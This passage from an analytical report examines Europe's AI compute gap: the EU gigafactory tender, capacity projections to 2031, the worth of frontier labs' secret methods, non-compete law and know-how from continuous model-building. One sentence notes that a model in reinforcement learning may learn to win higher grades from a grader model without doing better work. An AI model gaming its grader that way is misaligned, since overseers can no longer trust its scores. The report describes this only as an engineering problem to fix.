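Public money won't cover construction costs either. Earlier plans would have let bidders choose between an upfront contribution and a guaranteed purchase of computing time, but the final call offers only the purchase. The EU and national governments will pay in instalments over five years, starting when the site opens. A bidder can show this promise to a bank, but it still has to raise all the money for construction.

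EuroHPC had planned to choose the winners in early 2027 and have their gigafactories running within 18 months of signing contracts. Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target, more than three years after the Paris announcement. The second phase would follow within a year of new money becoming available.

The schedule has already slipped. Bids were due on 12 November 2026, but in October EuroHPC moved the deadline to 3 December because of a lack of bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). That is weak evidence of low interest, since companies often submit large bids in the last few days. On 5 November EuroHPC extended the deadline again, but only for the medium sites, to give governments time to finish their budget procedures and submit financial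 commitments (EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026)). Some of the national money for the first phase had therefore not yet been committed.

Bidding for the large sites has closed, but EuroHPC's page on the call doesn't list the number of bids. Nokia, Telia, Nscale, Verda and Skeleton announced in November that they also planned to bid to run sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden as a single gigafactory (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*). Under EuroHPC's rules, at least one site in a multi-site gigafactory must reach 75,000 H100-equivalents by itself.

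### Who would use the gigafactories

Researchers, public bodies and companies in the participating countries may use the machines, with a focus on start-ups and smaller firms, according to EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026). The EU and national governments together will normally buy computing time worth at most 34% of the equipment's cost. The operator can sell the rest to customers anywhere in the world, including American cloud companies. Those companies may control the capacity they rent, and their services may be exempt from the programme's general sovereignty rules. The operator must still screen all users, and a public board must approve access for non-EU customers that raise security concerns.

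Critics doubt that enough European customers exist. Andrea Renda and Nicoleta Kyosovska, whom Open Future quotes, warned that the sites could become "cathedrals in the desert". Open Future argues that if operators rent the machines to American companies to stay solvent, European taxpayers will subsidise the firms the EU wants to depend on less. Tim Höttges, chief executive of Deutsche Telekom, a potential bidder, has set conditions for taking part because the terms of the tender suggest that too little of the capacity would be used (Bernhard, in *Ausverkauft*). His opinion carries some weight because his company has just filled a data centre in Munich without public money.

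The Commission expects public buyers to provide the first guaranteed demand and others to follow. Bidders must show evidence of customers, such as letters of intent or signed contracts, and a timetable for moving from a few large customers to a broader European base. The Commission also has a strategy to increase the use of AI in European industry, with about €1 billion of funding. The Munich site suggests that Europe has unmet demand, but it is weak evidence that European customers would use 600,000 H100-equivalents. Its first stage had only about 25,000, the minimum for the first phase of a medium gigafactory.

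Another objection is that the sites don't suit the work Europeans need to do. CEPS argues that big, remote data centres are a poor choice for serving models to users, because users want quick responses and their requests don't have to go to one central place. For training frontier models, the sites are too small. If one lab had a whole large gigafactory for 90 days, at 35% utilisation, it could carry out

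100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × (7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is about 16 times the central estimate for Mistral Large 4, so it would be a big step up for Mistral or a new European lab. But it is about half the compute used to train Grok 4 in 2025. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, those in mid-2028 will be roughly 90 times as large.

Getting use of the whole machine would also be difficult. EuroHPC asks operators to offer undivided capacity for very large training runs only "on a best-efforts basis", alongside their commercial customers' work. At first, 40% to 50% of the publicly bought time will go to ready-made AI services for users such as public administrations and small firms. Serving many kinds of user at once makes sense for a public programme, but it doesn't give any of them a frontier training cluster.

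### Projections to 2030 and 2031

Two projections of Europe's relative computing capacity seem to conflict. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele expect Europe to have 3.2 million H100-equivalents by 2030 and the United States at least 19.4 million, which would cut the American lead from 11:1 to 6:1. Europe 2031 projects that Europe's share of world compute will rise from 5% to 8% in 2028, then fall to slightly below 5% in 2031.

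| | Andersson Lipcsey and Negele | Europe 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | H100-equivalents | gigawatts |
| Final year | 2030 | 2031 |
| Europe, final year | 3.2 million | about 17.5 |
| United States, final year | at least 19.4 million | about 260 |
| US-to-Europe ratio, 2026 | 11 to 1 | 16 to 1 |
| US-to-Europe ratio, final year | 6 to 1 | 15 to 1 |

(The American figure for Europe 2031 is 70% of its world total of 373 gigawatts.)

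Europe 2031 projects that Europe's computing capacity will grow about as fast as that of the United States between 2026 and 2031. Europe's share of world capacity falls after 2028 because the world total grows faster. The American share drops from 80% to 70%, while China reaches about 15% and the remaining countries about 10%, helped by projects such as a 5-gigawatt site in the United Arab Emirates.

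The ratio narrows to 6 to 1 in the RAND projection largely because the European total includes all confirmed and likely plans, while the American total is a minimum. That minimum, 19.4 million H100-equivalents, is also very low. The world probably had 12 to 17 million at the end of 2025, so the United States may have passed 19.4 million already. The European total of 3.2 million looks low as well. It equals about 3 gigawatts, at roughly a million H100-equivalents per gigawatt, and Europe 2031 projects 2.3 gigawatts in Europe by the end of 2026. The narrowing is therefore weak evidence that Europe will catch up.

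Europe 2031 has a different problem, which is that it calculates its world and European totals by different methods. The world total comes from a forecast of how many chips the industry can make, including chips for data centres that nobody has announced yet. The European total comes from a list of existing and announced sites. A European project announced in 2028 and finished in 2031 would be in the world total but not the European one, so some of the decline after 2028 is probably an artefact of the method. But the forecast also assumes that companies will build most of what they have announced, which is optimistic given Europe's queues for grid connections. The first error understates Europe's share and the second overstates it, and about 5% in 2031 is a reasonable central guess.

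The gigafactories make little difference to either projection. Their combined minimum of 0.93 gigawatts is about 5% of the capacity that Europe 2031 projects for the continent in 2031. Private projects, including gigawatt-scale sites in France and Portugal, account for most of the growth. Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious path on which Europe reaches 15% of world compute in 2031. That would take about 56 gigawatts, more than three times the default projection. Because large sites take years to build, most of the extra capacity would arrive only in 2030 and 2031, even if governments had decided on this path in 2026.

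## What the American labs keep secret, and how much it is worth

A lab with better methods needs fewer chips for the same result, so algorithmic secrets could explain some of Europe's lag. Public evidence suggests the leading labs' methods are some months ahead of what outsiders know, a lead roughly equivalent to having two to four times as much compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) attributes 80–90% of frontier performance to compute. Its method probably overstates that share, and it leaves out reasoning models, where the newest secrets matter most.

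### What the labs withhold

Architecture, the design of the network, is hard to hide once a model's weights are public, because anyone can read it off the files. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, catalogued 36 pre-training innovations in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The closed labs may have better designs, and the field's past progress gives a rough sense of how much better. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a 2026 essay by an outsider who has never trained a language model, puts the efficiency gain from better learning algorithms since 2018 at less than tenfold. That excludes the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all language models, and tricks for handling long inputs, which the essay doesn't try to quantify. A secret architecture that was ten times more efficient would therefore match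 about eight years of the field's progress.

The labs hide their training data better. Developers choose the proportions of code, web pages, books and other material, called the mixture, and filter out the worst of it. Even open-weight developers keep their mixtures secret, according to *How useful is the information you get*, a post by Buck and Anders for the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. AI companies also spend billions of dollars a year on material that human experts write for them.

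One public project gives an idea of what good data is worth. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat uses $73 of computing to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, which originally cost about $43,000. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and 8 from better data. The split is a guess. Nanochat's dataset is public, so at least some of the gains from filtering data are available to everyone.

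Outsiders know less about reinforcement learning. DeepSeek has published its algorithm, GRPO, but an algorithm is of little use without good training environments, and the American labs don't share theirs. Buck and Anders add that very little is public about how frontier companies train a model's character or combine safety training with training for skill.

How well a lab engineers its training system determines how much of its chips' theoretical speed it gets. One guess, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, is that on the same hardware a well-engineered system could run 20 times as fast as a hasty first version, and perhaps 3 times as fast as a version with months of work behind it. These gains are limited because no chip can be more than 100% busy. They also depend on the hardware, so Google's code for its own chips would do little for Mistral, which trains on Nvidia's.

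Labs rarely publish failed experiments, although doing so would save other labs the compute needed to repeat them. Buck and Anders think OpenAI's staff knew well before outsiders that simply scaling up reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks would not produce massive gains. Results like that could be especially valuable to Mistral, which can run far fewer experiments.

Finally, labs can use their unreleased models to write training data and grade answers for other models. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Buck and Anders think competition has since shortened such delays, but that a lab with a secure lead could lengthen them again.

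### From open papers to embargoes

Google researchers published the Transformer in 2017 for anyone to use. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 still gave the number of parameters, the number of training tokens and the share of training data from each source. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 gave none of these, citing competition and safety.

DeepMind published its research openly for longer. Its 2022 "Chinchilla" paper showed that developers had been training models that were too large on too little text, and proposed a better balance between model size and the amount of text. Arthur Mensch, a co-founder of Mistral, co-wrote it.

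In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepMind had introduced tougher internal reviews and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes how these rules may have made it harder to hire and keep staff. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks researchers' careers, found that in the second quarter of 2023 DeepMind hired about 12 research and engineering staff for each one it lost, but by the third quarter of 2026 it hired only about two. Zeki's researchers say the publishing rules may have put off people who wanted to do open science. Rivals' pay offers and DeepMind's turn towards products are at least as likely to be the cause.

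Labs also limit which projects their own staff can see, but these limits seem fairly loose. Buck and Anders estimate that a technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't. Anyone who resigns therefore takes a lot of knowledge with them, which is why the law on changing jobs matters.

### Non-competes and trade-secret suits

A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for some time after leaving. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, *Section 16600* (2024) of the state's Business and Professions Code voids such clauses in employment contracts "no matter how narrowly tailored", with a few exceptions. *Section 16600.5* (2023) extends this to contracts signed anywhere. An engineer can therefore move directly from OpenAI to Anthropic.

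British law lets an employer enforce a non-compete if it can show that the clause is reasonable. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reports that DeepMind has used such clauses to keep staff, particularly those working on its Gemini models, from joining rivals for months, and has kept some senior researchers on paid leave for a full year. Much of what a researcher knows can go out of date in a year. These clauses hurt European labs in particular, because DeepMind's London office is the obvious place for them to find people with frontier experience.

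On 9 October 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced plans for a law to stop non-competes from obstructing hiring by start-ups (James (2026), in *Non-compete clauses which ‘trap’ workers to be prevented under new law*). He gave no details, as the barristers' chambers 11KBW noted the same day (Crane (2026), in *Legislation on Non-Compete Clauses*), and the Budget later that month added few, according to Law360's *Budget Offers Slim Clarity On UK's Employment Law Priorities*.

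Whether AI labs benefit from the UK's reform of non-compete clauses will depend on the details. The Department for Business and Trade's *Working paper on options for reform of non-compete clauses in employment contracts* (2025) sets out the government's options, which include a complete ban, a limit on length and a ban below a salary threshold. A ban below a threshold wouldn't cover well-paid AI researchers. Even after a complete ban, employers could use garden leave, in which an employee who has resigned stays on the payroll but doesn't work. France, Germany and Italy allow non-competes but require the employer to pay compensation while the restriction applies.

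American labs can still sue over trade secrets. Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* reports that AI companies are doing so more often, partly because they have few other legal protections for their technology. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, accused OpenAI of obtaining source code and other secrets through engineers it had hired. But a federal judge dismissed the case for good in June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to take secrets, or that he disclosed any in a presentation he gave while OpenAI was recruiting him.

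Apple sued OpenAI in July 2026, but Law360's *Apple Alleges OpenAI, Ex-Employees Took Trade Secrets* describes a dispute about consumer hardware, not model training. Copied files leave traces, but it is much harder to prove that someone used a remembered result, such as which of three data mixtures worked best.

### Measuring the "secret sauce"

Mertens and colleagues, who work at MIT, tried to separate the value of compute from the value of secrets. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects. They then fitted this equation:

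ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + model

Here y is the model's score as a fraction, corrected for lucky guesses, and C is its training compute in FLOP, calculated with the 6 × N × D rule. The left-hand side is the log-odds of the score. Log-odds have no upper limit, so the equation can't predict a score above 100%, and the same increase in log-odds raises the score by less as it nears 100%.

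The models are divided into three release periods, and all models in the same period share a period term, which captures progress across the whole field. All of a company's models share a developer term, the "secret sauce", which measures how much better the company does than others with the same compute at the same time. The model term is whatever the other terms don't explain.

The coefficient of 0.79 means that ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds. A model that scores 50% has log-odds of ln(0.5 / 0.5) = 0. With ten times the compute it would have log-odds of 0.79, and its score would be

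e^0.79 / (1 + e^0.79) ≈ 2.20 / 3.20 ≈ 69%

Another tenfold increase would take it to about 83%. The same coefficient, 0.79, can also be used to express better methods as an equivalent increase in compute. The period term rose by 0.69 between the first period and the last, and 10^(0.69 / 0.79) ≈ 7.5, so shared progress had the same effect as 7.5 times as much compute.

The developer terms convert in the same way. Each factor in the table shows how much more a company got from its compute than small developers did. The factors for Microsoft and DeepSeek are in the paper, and the others are calculated from its coefficients.

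| Developer | Efficiency relative to small developers | Statistically significant at 5%? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61× | yes |
| Microsoft | 60× | yes |
| 01.AI | 23× | yes |
| xAI | 13× | no |
| OpenAI | 10× | no |
| Anthropic | 9× | no |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | 7× | yes |
| Google | 6× | yes |
| Meta | 5× | no |
| DeepSeek | 2.3× | no |

The largest differences are therefore between specialists in small models and minor developers, many of which are non-profits. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic are too imprecise to distinguish from no advantage. Mistral isn't one of the ten, but Mertens and colleagues report similar results when they add it.

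For the frontier, they compared the best models of the first and last periods. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored 30%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 85%. By their figures, compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer ("secret sauce") | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total | +2.5 |

(The parts don't add up exactly because of rounding.)

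Compute alone accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. The 80–90% figure comes from applying the equation to each model separately, which puts compute's share of predicted performance at 77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5.

Methods matter much more below the frontier. Among the ten developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, with secret sauce and shared progress contributing about equally. Even within one company, after allowing for compute and release date, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency was 41 times as efficient as one at the 10th. Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% remains unexplained.

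### Problems with the estimate

The data end in March 2025, and Mertens and colleagues excluded ten reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1, because they couldn't measure the compute those models use while working on an answer. When they included these models, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, though scale remained the largest factor. Labs have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning, so the study provides little evidence about the secrets that now matter most.

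The compute figures for 16 closed models are estimates from a website, LifeArchitect.ai. Its estimate for GPT-4.5 is 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, which came out months later and had an unusually large training run. If the true figure for GPT-4.5 was a tenth as large, compute would still account for most of the improvement in log-odds (2.1 of the 2.5 points).

Leaving out the 16 models doesn't solve the problem. It removes much of the evidence about the American labs, and the best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, whose compute also looks wrong. The paper gives it as 10^25.8 FLOP, which is what the 6 × N × D rule yields with all 671 billion of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, and only 37 billion are active for each token:

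6 × (671 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

The lower figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of 4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built on V3. From Llama 2 to DeepSeek-V3, log-odds rose by about 1.8. Compute accounts for 1.5 of that rise if we use the paper's compute figure, but only about 0.5 if we use the corrected one, so most of the improvement would come from better methods. This is only a rough check, because refitting the equation with corrected data would also change the coefficient. But it suggests that DeepSeek's efficiency was much better than the 2.3 in the table.

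The coefficient depends on which models are included. When Mertens and colleagues fitted the equation only to the larger models of major developers, it fell from 0.79 to 0.47. At that rate, ten times the compute raises a score from 50% to only 61%, and the 5,000-fold increase explains about 1.7 of the 2.5 points. The lower estimate is noisy because it is based on just 61 models, but these are the models most relevant to the frontier.

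Distillation creates the opposite error by making some developers look more inventive than they were. The equation counts the compute used to train the small model but not the compute used to train its teacher. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the most efficient model to pass the 15% threshold, by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model and retraining the smaller version with the original as its teacher. Microsoft trained its Phi models partly on text from stronger models. The two companies therefore top the efficiency table partly because of compute used to train other models. Mertens and colleagues deliberately include teacher models in their definition of secret sauce, which is reasonable for their purposes, but this means the 61-fold advantage isn't a measure of hidden ideas.

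The main result also rests on one benchmark. In the same analysis of a set of hard mathematics problems, compute accounts for a smaller share of frontier performance, 73–75%, and shared progress is estimated at 11 times. Neither test involves the long tasks on which labs now compete. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) shows that on any test with a maximum score, a model with a fixed budget eventually catches up with one whose budget keeps growing. On a measure without a maximum, such as the length of task a model can complete, the leader can stay ahead indefinitely. Using log-odds removes the maximum from the calculation, but a multiple-choice test still measures only the skills its questions require.

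Compute is still the largest single factor in most of these checks, but its share is probably below 80–90%. DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest exception.

### How fast secrets spread

A secret method is worth less once competitors can reproduce it, and DeepSeek publicly matched the basic idea behind o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, four months after its release. OpenAI was working on the method by November 2023 and kept it secret for ten months, until it released o1 in September 2024. It had used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem in a long chain of thought before answering. Google released an experimental reasoning model in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, with its weights and a paper describing the method. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 needed 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a tenth of its speculative figure for o1.

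The release of o1 itself revealed a lot, because once competitors could see that long chains of thought worked, they knew where to direct their research compute. Mistral, however, didn't release its first reasoning model, Magistral, until June 2025, nine months after o1 and about five months after DeepSeek's paper.

Other labs sometimes discover a secret independently. According to Buck and Anders, people at OpenAI and Anthropic already knew the Chinchilla result when DeepMind published it. A small academic team with few resources also came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, despite limited public information.

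Researchers who change employers take unpublished ideas with them. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to Zeki's data. DeepMind's share of the European, Middle Eastern and African hires that Zeki tracked fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% three years later, and Zeki names Mistral and Anthropic as the main beneficiaries. But staff move in both directions, and American labs usually pay more. They also keep their own weights private but can study the ones Mistral publishes.

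Competitors could also steal the labs' secrets. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Chinese firms could obtain algorithmic secrets and training data from American AI companies, which are vulnerable to hacking and to insiders. She also warned against assuming that Chinese progress comes only from theft, because China's engineers are innovative.

These delays allow a rough estimate of what secrecy is worth. If methods improve by a factor g each year and a follower learns of each improvement L months late, the leader's advantage is

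g^(L / 12)

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that g was about 4. The 7.5-fold shared progress that Mertens and colleagues measured works out at about 3.5 a year, though nearly all of it came before the middle of 2024. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that Amodei's figure double-counts some hardware improvements. If g is 4, making up for a four-month delay takes 1.6 times as much compute, six months 2 times, Magistral's nine months 2.8 times and a full year 4 times.

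Buck and Anders estimate that working inside a frontier company is worth only about 2.5 months of advance knowledge, which would amount to a factor of 1.3. But they were judging what helps with AI safety, and Buck hears more industry gossip than most people, so a figure for Mistral should be higher.

The formula leaves out the time between hearing of an idea and using it. A follower must first get the method to work and then train a new model, which might take three months. Two Chinese labs that watch the frontier closely, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying hasn't spared them most of the research. Rumours and papers also can't supply everything a follower needs. If Mistral hears in conversation that a rival trains on thousands of simulated office tasks, it still has to build or buy its own.

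## Know-how gained by building models continuously

Know-how is harder to measure than chips or secrets because it consists of what people and teams can do. There is good evidence that developing a model takes far more trial and error than the final training run alone, but little evidence that the skill fades quickly once a team stops. A new company can also hire people who already have much of this know-how. SpaceXAI, founded in 2023, reached the top of Artificial Analysis's index in a little over two years, though it also had an enormous amount of compute.

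### The Pleias argument

*EU AI* (Stasenko and Langlais, 2026) makes the clearest European case for this explanation. Stasenko and Langlais run Pleias, a small Paris lab that trains models on openly licensed text. They published the essay on 14 June, two days after Anthropic suspended access to its strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because of the US government's security concerns. The suspension lasted 18 days, according to Huxiu's *造，还是投降？* ("Build, or surrender?", 2026).

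Their central claim is that frontier model-building has become "a continuous practice rather than a project". They argue that the skill decays as soon as a developer stops, and that no amount of compute will restore it. If so, Europe can't stop making its own models now, build applications on other people's, and start again when it needs to.

Part of Stasenko and Langlais's reasoning is that training a language model now has little in common with how labs did it in 2023 and 2024. Developers now use very sparse mixtures of experts, low-precision arithmetic from the start of training, a lot of reinforcement learning, and recordings of AI agents at work. Stasenko and Langlais also count about ten competitive labs each in the United States and China but at most one in Europe, which leaves European engineers with few places to learn how to build models. Briefly's *AI Continent* quotes a 2025 comment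 by Langlais on an EU plan, in which he complained of "being surrounded by generals and regulators with no soldiers".

The two write from experience, but on a small scale. Pleias was founded in 2024, and its first models had between 350 million and 1.2 billion parameters, according to GENCI, the French agency for public supercomputing. Mistral Large 4 uses about 40 times as many for each token. Pleias also sells synthetic data and data tools, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that chips aren't the main bottleneck. The argument may still be right, and much of the mechanism is easy to check.

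### How models help to build the next model

No team can read trillions of words, so developers use an existing model to pick out the text worth training on. In 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, had Meta's Llama 3 score about 460,000 web pages for educational value. Its engineers trained a small, fast classifier on those scores, ran it over a collection of 15 trillion tokens, and kept about 1.3 trillion. A lab whose current model rates text more accurately gets better training data, which makes its next model better.

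Developers also use models to write training text. Vintage Data's *Synthetic pretraining*, a 2026 post by Langlais, describes synthetic sources growing towards trillions of tokens and taking a significant part of compute budgets. Often the model just rephrases existing text, turning a rambling web page into a clear explanation or a set of questions and answers. Hugging Face cites an experiment with more than 1,000 language models in which a mixture with about 30% rephrased text made pre-training 5 to 10 times faster. Producing the rephrased text also takes compute, so the net saving is smaller.

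*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) describes a more ambitious method, which teaches a model how documents relate to one another, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. The model can then write new documents related to the ones it already has. Pleias reports in *SYNTH* that two small models trained on under 200 billion synthetic tokens matched or outperformed models trained on 10 to 50 times as much data. This result is self-reported and may not carry over to large models.

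Synthetic text can also make a model worse if the model trains repeatedly on its own output with no new information, a problem researchers call model collapse. Developers avoid it by mixing in human text and checking what the model writes, and they get better at judging the proportions with practice.

In reinforcement learning, a model can produce the exercises, for example by planting the bugs that another model has to repair. DeepSeek said in December 2025 that it had generated more than 1,800 environments and 85,000 tasks for one of its models. The difficulty of the tasks matters a great deal. DeepSeek's GRPO algorithm has the model attempt each task several times and reinforces the attempts that did better than average. When every attempt fails, or every attempt succeeds, there is nothing to reinforce. If the model solves a task with probability p, the chance that n attempts give a mixed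 result is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The chance that eight attempts include both a success and a failure is 99% for a task the model solves half the time, but under 8% for one it solves 1% of the time. As a lab's model improves, last year's environments therefore lose much of their value, and the lab needs a steady supply of new tasks.

Some work, such as a legal memo, can't be checked with an automated test, so a second model grades it against a list of criteria. The model in training may learn to get higher grades without doing better work, so engineers have to look for this and fix the criteria. Stasenko and Langlais add that the models a lab uses as tools needn't be the ones it sells.

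Open publications document each of these uses, so that part of the Pleias argument is well supported, but it is unknown how much of the American lead comes from them. A trailing developer can also use someone else's model as a tool. Stasenko and Langlais accept that Europeans do this, but worry that the models they use are increasingly Chinese.

### What teams learn from experiments and failed runs

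Small experiments can mislead. Suppose a lab trains two models with 1 billion parameters on different data mixtures, and one scores slightly higher. At 100 billion parameters the order may reverse, because a larger model can learn things from difficult text that a small one can't. A team that has compared many small runs with the large ones that followed has a better idea of which small-scale results to trust.

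Some of this judgement ends up in software. The AI company Poolside has a tool called AutoMixer, which learns from experiments how the proportions of different data affect a model's abilities and then searches for the best mixture. In *Poolside's Model Factory*, Brandizzi likes the method but points out that it sets the mixture once, although what a model needs at 200 billion tokens differs from what it needs at 2 trillion. Poolside has described the tool but hasn't released the data, so someone who copied the design would still have to run the experiments.

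Large training runs also break down. Thomas van Osch, who trains models for OpenEuroLLM at the Dutch computing organisation SURF, has written an account of the work with separate chapters on watching over a run and on what happens when the loss, a measure of the model's prediction errors, starts to rise. Google's 2022 report on its PaLM model described about 20 sudden jumps in the loss. After each one, engineers restarted from a saved copy of the model from about 100 steps before the jump and skipped the next 200 to 500 batches of data.

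Meta's experience shows how much a company can improve at handling failures during training. When it trained OPT, a 2022 model, on 992 GPUs, its engineers restarted the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. In 2024 Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs. Training was interrupted unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, but only three of the interruptions needed much manual work. Better hardware may explain some of the improvement, but most of it probably came from software that Meta's engineers wrote in response to earlier failures.

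This kind of know-how doesn't stay scarce forever. Anyone can read Google's remedy, and DeepSeek reported that it trained V3 without ever having to go back to a saved copy of the model. The know-how that nobody has written down is worth more, but outsiders can't tell how much of it there is.

Customers are another source of experience. A lab whose model works on thousands of companies' software can see where the model gives up, misreads an instruction or breaks something, and can build training tasks around those failures. Contracts often forbid a developer to train on business customers' data, but it can still learn from complaints and usage statistics. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), argues that the leading providers' advantage lies increasingly in everything around the model, including the ability to improve it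 all quickly. But Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks the American labs' extra research compute, purchased data and user data give them only "relatively fine margins", since the best open-weight models had stayed about six months behind.

### Where the research compute goes

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) has the best numbers on how much trial and error model-building takes. This Epoch AI study compares three companies' spending on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the final training runs behind their released models. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and OpenAI's figures are earlier Epoch AI estimates. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the rest.

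| | OpenAI | MiniMax | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of spending | 2024 | Oct 2024–Sept 2025 | July 2024–June 2025 |
| R&D compute | $5 billion | $141 million | $216 million |
| Share spent on final runs | 9.6% | 22.6% | 12.3% |
| Final runs | $480 million | $32 million | $27 million |
| Everything else | $4.5 billion | $109 million | $189 million |

"Everything else" includes experiments at various sizes, synthetic data, basic research and models the company never released. OpenAI spent 24 times as much on it as Z.ai and 41 times as much as MiniMax.

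The exact shares are uncertain because Denain and Wu had to assume how efficiently the companies used their chips and what they paid for them. The cost of one of MiniMax's video models, Hailuo 02, is particularly uncertain, and excluding all of the company's video models lowers its share to about 12%. The figures also measure spending, not computation. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the gap in FLOP is probably smaller. But final runs would remain a minority of spending under any plausible assumption.

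At MiniMax's ratio, a European lab that used a whole large gigafactory for a 90-day final run would need another 310 days on the same machine for everything else. At OpenAI's ratio, it would need about another 850. Mistral's two-month run on its Large 4 cluster took up about 16% of a year, so the cluster could support research on MiniMax's or Z.ai's pattern if Mistral didn't need it to serve customers.

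The split doesn't prove that skill decays, because experiments also produce written results, which a company can store or lose to a rival. Denain and Wu looked for signs that followers save on research by copying. If followers do this, a larger share of their compute should go to final runs. MiniMax fits that pattern but Z.ai doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

### Where experienced people work and what they earn

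Europe has people with frontier experience, but most of them work for American companies. The largest group is at Google DeepMind's London office, and OpenAI and Anthropic also employ researchers in London and Zurich. In December 2024 OpenAI hired Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, who had worked together at Google DeepMind in Zurich, to open its own office there. Six months later Meta hired all three, and they stayed in Switzerland.

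Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, opposes leaving frontier models to others and published the essay *Build or surrender* in October 2026. *Mistral-Chef* (Cornelißen, 2026) sets out his case and the opposing one. Huxiu, discussing the essay, adds that frontier labs anchor researchers and start-ups, and that the core skill of training models stays at their headquarters. Mistral's history supports the first point, since its founders came from DeepMind and Meta. The second is too strong, as the work of Google's DeepMind in London shows.

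Pay draws people to the American firms. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2025 that OpenAI's stock awards averaged about $1.5 million per employee that year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive replied that only a few senior people got such offers. CFG says Europe struggles to retain machine-learning engineers.

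Even so, a small core team costs less than the chips it needs. Giving a hundred researchers OpenAI's average stock compensation would cost $150 million a year, about half the price of Mistral's Large 4 cluster. Training models accounted for $4.1 billion of Anthropic's roughly $9.7 billion in projected expenses for 2025, according to Epoch AI, which couldn't separate out staff costs. A European lab can more easily match an American lab's salaries than offer shares in a company worth $1 trillion or access to a hundred times as much compute.

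Some senior researchers have started companies in Europe anyway. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, chose Paris for AMI Labs, and David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the Go program AlphaGo, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. Each company raised about $1 billion in 2026, which shows that investors will fund experienced people in Europe. LeCun wants to build systems that learn how the physical world behaves, and Silver wants systems that learn from their own experience instead of human text. Neither is trying to improve today's language models, so their companies do little to close the gap in that area in the short term. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) reports that funding and regulation remain obstacles for European start-ups.

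### Can a European lab hire the know-how?

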